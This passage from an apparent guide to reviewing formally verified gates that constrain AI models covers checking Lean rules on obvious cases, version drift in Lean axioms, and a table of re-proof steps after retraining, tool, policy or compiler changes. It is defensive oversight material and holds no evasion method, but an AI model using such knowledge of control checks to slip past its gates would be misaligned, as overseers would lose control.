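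The reviewer should then try the formal rule on cases with an obvious answer, such as a payment with no approval. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all their proofs. This advice also makes sense for anyone who signs off on a verified gate.

### After something changes

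A review applies to one version of a system. When Artificial Wasteland tried its 26 files with Lean 4.36.0, two no longer compiled. Eight theorems in other files now listed `Classical.choice` among their axioms, although nobody had edited the files, because the new release used a different built-in proof of a routine fact about equality. This didn't change what the theorems meant, but it contradicted the website's description of them. A supplier should always specify the Lean version, which only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions did.

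Other changes can require new proofs, depending on how engineers have connected the proved part to the model:

| Change | Gate that works with any model | Proof that assumes a contract | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model retrained | Nothing | Verify the new network against the contract | Nothing |
| Tool added | Route the tool through the gate. Prove the theorem again if the gate's code changes | Prove the system theorem again if the tool affects the software or machine it describes | Nothing, if the tool uses only accepted answers |
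| Policy edited | Review the new rules. Prove the theorem again unless it covers every policy, as LeanGuard's does | Prove the new safety property. If it needs a stricter contract, verify the network again | Prove the checker again if the definition of a right answer changes |
| Proof assistant upgraded | Rebuild, list the axioms and recheck | Do the same, and confirm that the solver's result still matches the contract | Rebuild and recheck. If the proof assistant is the checker and the upgrade fixes a kernel fault, recheck old answers too |
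| Compiler upgraded | Test the new program. Prove it again if the proof is about machine code | Do the same, and check that the network's rounding errors stay within the margin | Test the new program. Prove it again if the proof is about machine code |
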